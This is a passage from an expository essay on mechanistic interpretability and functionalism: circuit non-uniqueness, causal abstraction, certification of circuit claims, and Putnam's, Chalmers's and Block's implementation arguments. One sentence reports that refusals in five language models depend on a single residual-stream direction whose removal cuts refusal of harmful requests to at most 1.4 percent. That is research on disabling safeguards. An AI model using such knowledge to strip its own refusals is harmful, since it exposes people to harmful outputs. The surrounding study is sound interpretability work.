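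The cause of the disorder is less clear. Kumar and colleagues do not think gradient descent always leads to it. They point to a 2011 experiment in which an evolutionary search for a specific Picbreeder image, without human choices along the way, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can also find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), AI models took the place of Picbreeder's visitors. The output of their skull network changed smoothly when its weights changed, but no weight controlled just the mouth or the eyes.

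Kumar and colleagues also suspect that large language models are fractured. Part of their evidence is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. More training data may have merged separate procedures into one, or it may just have covered more cases. These inconsistent answers are a difference in behavior, so they are a different kind of evidence from the two networks whose skull images look alike.

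### What the difference does to later training

A hidden difference in how networks are organized can show up when training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this first on the function |x|. They built one network by hand from ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so that a single later weight can set the slope on both sides of zero. They trained others from scratch to match |x|. The trained networks fit |x| well on the training interval but not reliably outside it, so the two kinds of network do not compute the same function.

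Lehman and Stanley then retrained each network on positive inputs only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it back to 1. After 20 rounds, the handmade network still gave nearly correct answers for negative inputs, while the trained networks' answers had become much worse. But when the new target was a sawtooth wave, the handmade network did worse than the trained ones.

The Picbreeder networks showed the same pattern. When they were retrained to change one part of the image, such as opening and closing the skull's mouth, they preserved the rest much better than the trained copies did. But both kinds of network forgot a lot when they were retrained to add an X to one side of the skull.

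In one control, Lehman and Stanley added spare units with outgoing weights close to zero to the Picbreeder networks. The images stayed the same, but forgetting increased with the number of spare units.

### A loop and a chain

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two systems with provably identical input-output behavior. Each has four units that are either on or off, and all units update at once. The first system is recurrent, meaning that its connections form loops. Each unit is supposed to turn on if an odd number of the other three are on, and it follows this rule with a probability of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the unit.

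The second network is a feedforward chain. Its first unit is a fair coin, and each later unit copies the one before it with probability 0.697.

In both systems the input is the state of unit 1, which the experimenter sets. The output, two updates later, is the state of unit 1 in the recurrent network or unit 3 in the chain. If no unit made errors, the recurrent network would return its input. For example, if only unit 1 is on, units 2, 3 and 4 each have one active input and turn on. Unit 1 then has three active inputs and turns on again. The starting states of the other units do not matter, because each enters the calculation twice and cancels out.

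With errors, the output is less reliable. If a unit is correct with probability p, its fidelity is 2p − 1, which is zero for pure guessing and 1 for perfect reliability. The fidelities along the way multiply:

$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \approx 0.155$$

The output therefore equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578. In the chain, the signal passes through two links, each with a fidelity of 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155. The two systems have exactly the same input-output law, whatever states the other units start in.

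The two networks differ in integrated information (φ). Roughly, φ measures how much influence on its own past and next states a system loses under the least damaging cut. Integrated information theory, a disputed theory of consciousness, identifies φ with consciousness. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits, while the chain has a φ of zero because its first unit has no inputs, so cutting the connections into that unit changes nothing.

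The match is exact only for these inputs and outputs and for a delay of two updates. After one update or three, the corresponding units of the two systems behave differently. But He and colleagues prove that, for any single delay, every recurrent network of this kind has a feedforward counterpart with a φ of zero and the same input-output law at that delay. The counterpart contains a separate copy of all the units for each time step.

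Input-output trials at the chosen delay cannot tell the original pair of networks apart, no matter how many are run. Recording a single unit in the middle gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

φ is a poor measure of how different two mechanisms are, though, because it can jump. In a similar network whose four units are equally reliable, φ is 1.13 bits, and the slightest drop in one unit's reliability lowers it to 0.33. What matters in the example is that one system has a loop and the other does not.

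### How many parts carry the answer

He and his colleagues also looked for differences between trained networks. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to read six binary digits and report, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. There are only 64 such sequences, so the networks give the same answers on all of them, though perhaps with different probabilities.

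To find out which hidden units carry the running count, the experimenters used an interchange intervention. They let a network read two different beginnings, copied the values of some units from the first run into the second, and continued the second run. The intervention succeeds if the output follows the beginning the values came from. The circuit size is the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. Ten networks had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three, and one had a size of four.

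They did the same with the attention heads of six language models. The correct next word after a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A second prompt repeats Mary's name instead, so the correct next word is "John". The experimenters replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token of the first prompt with their outputs on the second, and checked whether the model now preferred "John". The table shows how often it did for the best set of heads of each size.

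| Model | Accuracy on the task | Best two heads | Best three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 46.6% | 90.5% |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 99.2% |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 95.6% | 99.7% |

At a threshold of 90 percent, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other five models needs two. All six have the same architecture, but OpenAI released GPT-2 small and a different group trained the other five with its own recipe, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. Those five differ only in their seeds, and at a threshold of 95 percent, three of them still need two heads while the models with seeds 49 and 343 need three.

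These counts depend heavily on the threshold. Seed 343's best pair and GPT-2 small's best set of three each pass the 90 percent threshold by half a percentage point. During training, one seed model's circuit size at the 95 percent threshold went from two to three and back while its accuracy hardly changed. All six models are equally accurate in that they nearly always choose the right name, but nobody has shown that any two of them compute the same function.

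The five seed models also have a lot in common. In four of them, the best pair consists of one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10. In the fifth, the heads are in layers 8 and 9. The heads' numbers within a layer differ from model to model, but the numbering is arbitrary because reordering the heads of a layer is a symmetry.

### What it costs to certify a claim

A researcher can test a set of heads on only a finite number of prompts, so a success rate just above 90 percent could be luck. He and colleagues worked out how many interventions it takes to be sure. They define a certificate as a rule that may assert a claim at any time but has at most a small probability α of ever asserting it if it is false. The cost depends on the information distance D*, which is how much evidence an average intervention gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim would be false. A certificate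 that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions. Suppose that α is 0.05 and the claim is that a certain set of heads succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. If the true rate is 94 percent, D* is about 0.0102, and the minimum is 293 interventions. If the true rate is 92 percent, the minimum is about 1,260. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the cost. When D* is zero, as it is for someone who observes only the inputs and outputs of the loop and the chain, no amount of data is enough.

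In practice, certification took more interventions than these minimums, and the number varied in the same way. Certifying that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, where the best pair succeeds 97.5 percent of the time, and 72,728 for seed 343, where it succeeds 90.5 percent of the time. The usual shortcut is to estimate the success rates on a batch of prompts and accept any set above the threshold. When the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this shortcut led to a false conclusion 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent with 2,000.

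He and colleagues then audited seven newer language models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test they registered the claim, the candidate sets of heads and the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and for 89 percent of these the number fell within the predicted range. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recall countries' capitals almost perfectly, but at the 90 percent threshold the 1.5-billion-parameter model needs exactly two heads for this, while the smaller and larger models need exactly three.

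In five of the models, they also certified that refusals depend on a single direction in the residual stream. These models normally refused 65 to 91 percent of harmful requests, but at most 1.4 percent with that direction removed.

A certificate of this kind covers one type of intervention on one type of prompt. It shows that swapping certain heads is enough to change the answer, but not what those heads compute or whether swapping a different set would also change it.

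### The clock and the pizza

An older example, which He and colleagues cite as a precedent, is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods that small transformers learn for this addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, as on a 12-hour dial, where 3 is at 90 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees.

The clock method adds the angles, which gives 240 degrees, or 8 o'clock. The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 120 degrees, and doubles that angle to get 240 degrees as well. The pizza method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, because the halfway point is then at the center and has no direction. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle need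 not be opposite on another.

If θ is a number's angle, the score that one circle gives to a possible answer c is

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)\ \text{(clock)}, \qquad \left|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\right|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)\ \text{(pizza)}$$

Both methods give the right answer the highest score, but with the pizza method the score also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. This extra factor is 0.87 for 3 + 5 and 0.26 for 3 + 8. A clock network and a pizza network can therefore both be right every time without computing the same function, because they can assign different probabilities to the answers.

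Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform and the clock method in networks with ordinary attention. In 2025, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues disputed that these were two algorithms. They grouped all the units that respond to the same circle and found that each group's activations form the same shape under both kinds of attention. They concluded that the networks use one algorithm.

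The disagreement is partly about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Both methods put the numbers on circles and combine the evidence, but only one adds the angles.

### Coordinates or computation?

A useful test is to change a quantity inside each network and compare the effects. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) points out that two representations can produce all the same observed outputs and still respond differently to such interventions. If two networks differ only in their coordinates, every intervention on one has a counterpart in the other with the same effect. For example, if a unit in one network always gives twice the value of its partner in the other, setting the first to 8 has the same effect as setting the second to 4.

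By this test, reordering and rescaling units, changing the basis inside an attention head, and rotating the residual stream are all changes of coordinates. Rescaling still alters the similarity matrix, so a difference between two networks' similarity matrices is not evidence that their computations differ.

Idle and duplicate units don't change how a network computes its output, since removing the idle units and merging the duplicates leaves the same steps from input to output. These units can affect later training, but so can a simple rescaling.

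Some exact symmetries do more than change coordinates. For example, one can replace ReLU(a − b) with ReLU(b − a), adding and removing other units to compensate, which turns b + ReLU(a − b) into a + ReLU(b − a). Both expressions equal the larger of a and b on every input, but the two networks compute it differently because they lose different information along the way.

The recurrent network and the chain also compute differently, since cutting the connections into the chain's first unit has no effect and the recurrent network has no such unit. A functionalist has to decide whether to include that difference in the machine table.

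The differences between the skull networks and between the circuit sizes are also evidence of different computations, because the known symmetries cannot explain either. Replacing a head's whole output has the same effect whichever coordinates the head uses internally, so a change of coordinates cannot turn a two-head circuit into a three-head circuit. But the skull networks match only on a grid of pixels, and the language models match only in their accuracy on a task. Some of the differences in how these trained networks compute may therefore reflect differences in the functions they compute.

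## Does a network have one correct description of its computation?

A network's weights determine its function and every intermediate value it computes on each input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, try to describe this computation more briefly, as an algorithm with a few steps, and to identify which units carry out each step. Several such descriptions may fit the same network.

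*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, even if we switch off just one unit, either A or B, by fixing it at 0. A alone, B alone and the two together are three different circuits that each reproduce the network's behavior perfectly.

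### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks small enough to search systematically. They trained one network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, to compute XOR, this time on inputs of 0 and 1.

To find circuits, they listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, ran each one with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that still got every test example right. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that was consistent with the units feeding it.

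One unit can allow several readings. Suppose it outputs 0 when both of its inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if outputs of 1 or more count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be written as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a", and there are 56 such formulas up to the length they allowed. For two of these, they tried to match the formula's intermediate steps to groups of units. They tested each match with interchange interventions, which copy values from one run into another. A match was perfect if every swap changed the network's output exactly as the corresponding swap changed the formula's. They found 159 perfect matches, including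 some for both formulas.

These totals overstate the variety of algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm found in two sets of units as two explanations. Even if each algorithm is counted only once, two different formulas fit the same network.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one algorithm match. Spare capacity probably contributes, since networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

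### Interchangeable units in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can test every subset of a small group of units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of selected groups of 12 feedforward units in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to get from the tower to France and from France to Paris. Yavuz ran each model on a question about the first step, whose answer is France, and copied the values of the 12 units into a run on the full question. Across the three models, this made the first-step answer the preferred one in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the values of 12 random units never had this effect. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no units in common were each enough to change the answer.

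Although this resembles the example with A and B, each subset may work because its units' small effects add up to enough, not because it is a complete route to an answer. Separate subsets worked in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly favored the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored it. The units' effects also roughly added up. There can be less choice among attention heads, since He and colleagues found exactly one sufficient pair of heads in each of their five seed models.

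### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which the model should predict D after a prompt of the form A B C D … A B C. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran each of these five conditions three times on each model, with new tokens each time, which gave 75 circuits.

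Here a circuit is a set of connections, or edges, between attention heads and feedforward layers. The search method removes an edge if replacing the values it carries with those from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the output. It kept 2.8 percent of the edges in the largest model and about 31 percent in the smallest.

Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the kind of token did.

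They then tested whether edges found for only one band help that band in particular. Adding one band's specific edges to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 percent as much as on the band the edges came from. In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the accuracy lost when keeping only the edges common to all five.

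A test like this might be unable to detect real differences. To check, the team trained small transformers on a task where the first token determined whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing. In six of these models, switching off attention heads damaged only copying, and switching off feedforward layers damaged only recall. The same search found different circuits for copying and recall, and this time adding the edges specific to one did not help the other at all.

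Makou and colleagues conclude that the copying circuits are different samples from a set of functionally interchangeable ones, but the circuits they extracted were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens were 92.1 percent accurate on common tokens, while circuits found with common tokens were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-token circuits being larger.

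### The opposite conclusion from GPT-2

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analyst's choices while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (the one in which John gives a drink to Mary) fixed. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of seven settings that published work leaves open, such as how to score a circuit and what to put in place of the deleted edges. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

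The median pair of circuits overlapped by 4 percent. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might have to file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Two randomly chosen circuits produced different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1 percent of the circuits, placed the behavior in early layers, and the second most common, produced by 28.5 percent, placed it in late layers.

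Mahale also checked which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on about 60 percent of the prompts, counting shared successes and shared failures, which is almost exactly the agreement expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Mahale takes this as evidence against Makou and colleagues, because interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

The circuits in this comparison differ greatly in size, though. A third of them have 10 edges, and more than a quarter have 10,000 of the model's 32,491. A 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1 percent, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Circuits of the least accurate sizes get 51 percent of the prompts right, about the same as guessing between the two names, so they are little evidence of how many ways the model can do the task. When Mahale compared only circuits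 of equal size and looked only at the layers, the statements differed for 27.1 percent of pairs, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits.

Size does not explain everything, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even at sizes where the circuits were 95 percent accurate. But Makou and colleagues might have found similarly low agreement if they had corrected for chance. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93 percent of examples. The circuits' average accuracy in these models ranged from 88 to 96 percent, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79 to 92 percent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated.

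Two circuits can copy a token in the same way and still fail on different prompts because each is missing different edges, so unrelated mistakes don't show that the circuits use different methods. Edge transfer between conditions is better evidence of a shared method. Makou and colleagues found such transfer on the copying task, which makes a good case that differences between circuits there do not reflect different computations. Mahale did not test for transfer, and settling the question for Mahale's task would require a similar test restricted to accurate circuits.

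### Can a stricter standard pick one description?

One reply to non-uniqueness is to require an explanation to predict the results of interventions as well as the network's normal output. In the example with A and B, suppose that X is 0 and we set A to 1. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B gives 0 because A isn't part of it. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units predicts every such result, so intervening on one unit at a time is enough to choose among the circuits.

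The description can also depend on the kind of intervention. Yavuz found 12 units in a small Qwen model whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer to questions about capitals by 27 percent. Replacing the units' values with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The model relied on these units, but they carried nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm.

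Preferring simpler descriptions works less well. With A and B, it excludes the only circuit that passes every intervention, and the other two are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an otherwise successful explanation.

The most developed stricter standard is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map from the network's states to the algorithm's states gives the same result whether we intervene on the network and then apply the map, or apply the map and then make the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues think this could help because it requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, which their own tests did not require. They did not measure how many of their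 159 matches would meet this standard. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

Part of the difficulty is that an intervention changes one variable and leaves the others alone, so its meaning depends on what the variables are. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four binary inputs. Write [p = q] for 1 if p and q are equal and 0 if they are not. One description has two intermediate steps:

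$$B_1=[a_1=a_2],\qquad B_2=[a_3=a_4],\qquad C=[B_1=B_2]$$

Another description of the same system keeps the first step, D₁ = B₁, but computes the final answer from all four inputs as its second variable, D₂. The output C copies D₂. Each pair of variables can be calculated from the other, since B₂ = [D₁ = D₂].

For the inputs (1, 1, 0, 1), B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and the output is 0. Setting B₁ to 0 changes the output to 1. In the second description, setting D₁ to 0 leaves the output at 0. These results are consistent because setting D₁ to 0 while D₂ stays at 0 amounts to changing B₁ and B₂ together. Both descriptions correctly predict the effects of their own interventions, but they differ on whether the first comparison affects the output.

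If the system were a circuit board with one wire for B₁ and another for B₂, there would be good reason to consider the first description the right one. A transformer's residual stream has no such wires, since rotating it leaves the function unchanged. Researchers therefore search for a change of variables that makes an algorithm fit the network, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes methods that learn one.

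The search for an algorithm that matches a network must limit which maps it allows between the two. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that a perfect match always exists if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Allowing only linear maps removes this problem, but they may miss information that the network uses and encodes nonlinearly.

### When several descriptions are all true

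Two different descriptions of a computation can both be true. A program that trains a network with Adam is also running gradient descent, because Adam is a version of gradient descent. Similarly, a network can carry out a sequence of matrix multiplications and also compare pairs of inputs. The second description leaves out details that the first includes.

Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by keeping the level of detail fixed, but some of the conflicts they found may be weaker than they appear. The unit that outputs 0, 1 or 2 counts how many of its inputs are on. Reading it as OR separates a count of 0 from the other two, and reading it as AND separates a count of 2 from the other two. These readings conflict only if someone also claims that the rest of the network uses one distinction and not the other, which an intervention can sometimes test.

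One can also accept that an explanation need not be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. When the available tests cannot distinguish between candidate explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, for example by stating that either of two pathways is sufficient.

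This is harder for a functionalist to accept than for an engineer. If a system has a certain mental state because it realizes a certain machine table, it matters whether the system really realizes that table or can merely be described as realizing it.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of this problem. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object realizes every finite automaton that has no inputs or outputs. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

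A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical condition never repeats, because the light and gravity that reach it keep changing. We can label its conditions s₁ to s₇ over the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. If we define physical state a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If these claims are right, a rock realizes the machine table of a human mind, and machine tables cannot explain what makes something a mind.

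Chalmers objects that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. Like the bucket of water in the first section, it does not satisfy the table's counterfactuals. Its transitions are unreliable, since a gust of wind at 12:01 might have put it into a condition outside b. And if the automaton has a rule that takes state C to state D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule unless the run includes C.

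Chalmers shows why this reply is not enough by itself. Suppose an object contains a clock, which moves reliably through conditions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set.

1. Write [i, j] for the clock at i and the dial at j. The dial is actually at 1, so the object goes through [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on. Label these with the states of the automaton as it runs from its starting state.
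2. If some state has not come up, give its label to [1, 2], and label [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on with the states that follow it.
3. Continue with further dial settings until every state has been used.

Every transition is now reliable, including those from states that never occur in the actual run. A clock with a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, even under the counterfactual conditions that the rock failed.

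For this reason, Chalmers requires more structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of values rather than a single label. An object implements the automaton only if each entry in the list corresponds to a separate part of the object, and the parts affect one another as the automaton's rules specify. Ten parts with two values each have 1,024 possible combinations, and each combination must lead to the right next one, however the object got there. The clock and dial don't have ten parts that interact in this way.

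Putnam's second claim, which bears more directly on neural networks, is that almost any system with the same input-output behavior as an automaton realizes that automaton. Two networks that compute the larger of a and b by different steps would then realize all the same automata, and a functionalist could say no more about them than a behaviorist can. The requirement of separate parts is meant to block this claim too, because the parts must respond correctly when someone changes them one at a time.

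### How much indeterminacy is left

Chalmers's conditions rule out the rock and the wall. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton running a particular program. Chalmers can accept this because he holds that matching a trace is not the same as implementing the automaton.

Trained networks are much better candidates than rocks. An experimenter can set any unit to any value and see what follows, so claims about counterfactuals are testable. Even the 159 matches in the XOR network counted only if they predicted the result of every swap. It is still uncertain which groupings of the network's states count as its parts. Geiger and colleagues' two descriptions both have separate variables with the right counterfactuals, so Chalmers's conditions don't rule out either one unless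 something else determines which variables are the real ones.

Rescorla writes in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that several philosophers have proposed allowing only "natural" groupings of physical states. In 1996, Chalmers doubted that the distinction between natural and unnatural states was objective, but he later tentatively saw merit in the idea. Another proposal is that one uniform mechanism must produce each transition. In interpretability, the restriction to linear maps has a similar purpose. According to Rescorla, nobody, including Chalmers, has definitively resolved every worry of this kind.

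Rescorla also argues that a model describes a system only relative to a practice of using such models, much as a recipe describes cooking only to people who understand its words. Once the practice is settled, the description is objectively true or false. On this view, researchers who agree on what counts as a variable and an intervention can be right or wrong about a network, and some disagreements arise because researchers haven't agreed on those terms.

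The remaining indeterminacy is therefore much smaller than Putnam claimed, but it may still be too much for some forms of functionalism. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, points out that one system can implement several automata at once under Chalmers's account. If implementing the right automaton is enough for having a certain mind, then a brain or network that implements two such automata would seem to have two minds.

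## Is a language model's machine table its weights, its function or something between?

Suppose a device receives 0s and 1s, one at a time, and reports after each one whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Two states are enough for this:

| Input | In state E | In state O |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report "even"; stay in E | Report "odd"; stay in O |
| 1 | Report "odd"; go to O | Report "even"; go to E |

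The device starts in E. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 it reports odd, even, even, odd. If we swap the names E and O throughout, so that the device starts in O, the resulting table is isomorphic to the original.

A counter can do the same job with four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3. An input of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and an input of 1 moves it up by one, or from 3 back to 0. The counter outputs "even" in states 0 and 2, and "odd" in states 1 and 3. On 1, 1, 0, 1 it goes through states 1, 2, 2 and 3, and its outputs are again odd, even, even, odd. No input sequence can distinguish it from the two-state device. Renaming states can't make the tables match, because one has four states and the other has two, but merging 0 with 2 and 1 with 3 turns the counter's table into the two-state one.

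A standard theorem of automata theory generalizes this. Removing a finite automaton's unreachable states and merging any states that give the same outputs for every sequence of further inputs produces the smallest automaton with that behavior. Every other automaton of the same size and behavior is isomorphic to it, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states. This is because the behavior determines which input histories share a state. Two histories lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when every continuation gives the same outputs after both. For parity, all histories with an even number of 1s lead to one state, and all those with an odd number lead to the other.

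Anyone who knew a device's complete behavior could therefore work out its minimal table without opening it. But a device need not run its minimal table. If minds always did, functionalism would add nothing to behaviorism. One parity device might contain a switch that flips at every 1, and another a wheel that makes a quarter turn at every 1. If the wheel sticks in position 3, the first wrong report comes at the fourth 1, whereas a stuck switch causes one at the first or second 1.

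The wheel also realizes the two-state table if we count opposite positions as one state. Putnam's definitions allow both descriptions. Hensel writes in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back* that Putnam left it to future science to find the right level.

### Four candidate tables

The most abstract machine table for a language model with frozen weights treats each whole context, meaning all the text so far, as a state. The input is one more token, the output is the list of probabilities for the token after it, and the next state is the lengthened text. This table contains only texts and probabilities, so it is the network function in another form, and every weight setting in the fiber shares it. The table is far too large to store, since Llama 2 7B accepts up to 4,096 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, which allows about 10 to the power 18,453 full-length contexts. A program can instead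 use the model's 6.7 billion weights to calculate any row when it needs one.

A more detailed table has the activations of each layer as its states. Let T be the rule that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's. A symmetry replaces the activations h of the earlier layer with g(h) and those of the later layer with g′(h), where g and g′ are invertible. The symmetric copy then follows the rule

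$$T' = g'\circ T\circ g^{-1}$$

In words, the transformed network converts its state into the original's terms, applies the original rule, and converts the result back into its own terms. Every state of one network has exactly one partner in the other, so the tables are isomorphic. In the nine-parameter network from the first section, the input (5, 3) produces the hidden state (2, 0), or (0, 2) after the hidden units are swapped. Both states give the output 2.

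Some pairs of networks in a fiber are not related in this way. For example, the earlier networks b + ReLU(a − b) and a + ReLU(b − a) compute the same function, but no renaming matches their states. Separately trained language models may differ in the same way, and they usually compute somewhat different functions as well.

Idle units resemble the counter's extra states. The network b + ReLU(a − b) has the same state for the inputs (1, 4) and (2, 4), but adding an unused unit that computes ReLU(a) splits this state into (4, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2). Merging the two again seems harmless because they have the same consequences, but the same is true of the two states that a + ReLU(b − a) has for these inputs, (1, 3) and (2, 2), since both add up to 4. If we merge those as well, only one state per output is left, and the difference between the two methods disappears. A functionalist who wants a table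 between the weights and the function therefore needs a reason to stop merging before this happens.

The strictest option is to include the weights' numerical values in the table. Almost every symmetric copy then counts as a different machine.

Finally, one can treat the weights as data. Computers run language models with a general program that loads a file of weights and carries out the multiplications. The same program works whether the weights come from a long training run or a random number generator. Alan Turing's universal machine likewise has one fixed table and reads the description of another machine from its tape. On this reading, the machine table belongs to the program, and the weights are on the tape.

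### A machine with the intelligence of a toaster

The best-known objection to the whole-context table is based on a machine that Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. When someone types a sentence A, the machine picks a listed conversation that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. When the person replies with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B, C and types its fourth sentence. The machine can respond sensibly to anything the person types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster".

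Block uses the machine to defend psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Psychologism implies only that some kinds of processing are not good enough, so Block would call Martians intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from ours.

One version of the lookup machine moves down a tree in which each branching point stands for the conversation so far, so it is an automaton whose states are whole contexts. It also satisfies the counterfactuals, because the tree has a branch for every remark the person could have made. If the tree also stored a language model's probabilities, the machine would realize the model's whole-context table. A functionalist who identifies minds by that table would then have to treat the model and the lookup machine alike, even though machine tables were supposed to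 improve on behaviorism by including inner states.

Block estimates that an hour of conversation would take about 10 to the power 1,500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. His argument requires only that a machine storing these strings be logically possible, because he is disputing a claim about what intelligence is. One could add the requirement that an intelligent system avoid searching through exponentially many possibilities. Block replies that this requirement concerns internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism.

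The argument does not show that language models are unintelligent. Block compares the lookup machine to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, so Jones only repeats their moves. Block grants that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it. A language model is too small to store its possible conversations, so it has to calculate its answers, but that alone doesn't show whether it calculates them in a way that counts as intelligent.

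A behaviorist can accept that the machine has a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the related view that a system's beliefs and intelligence depend only on how its outputs vary with its inputs. Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with an Excel workbook that is a machine table, with one sheet per state. On each sheet, the first column lists possible sensory inputs, the second gives the output to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next.

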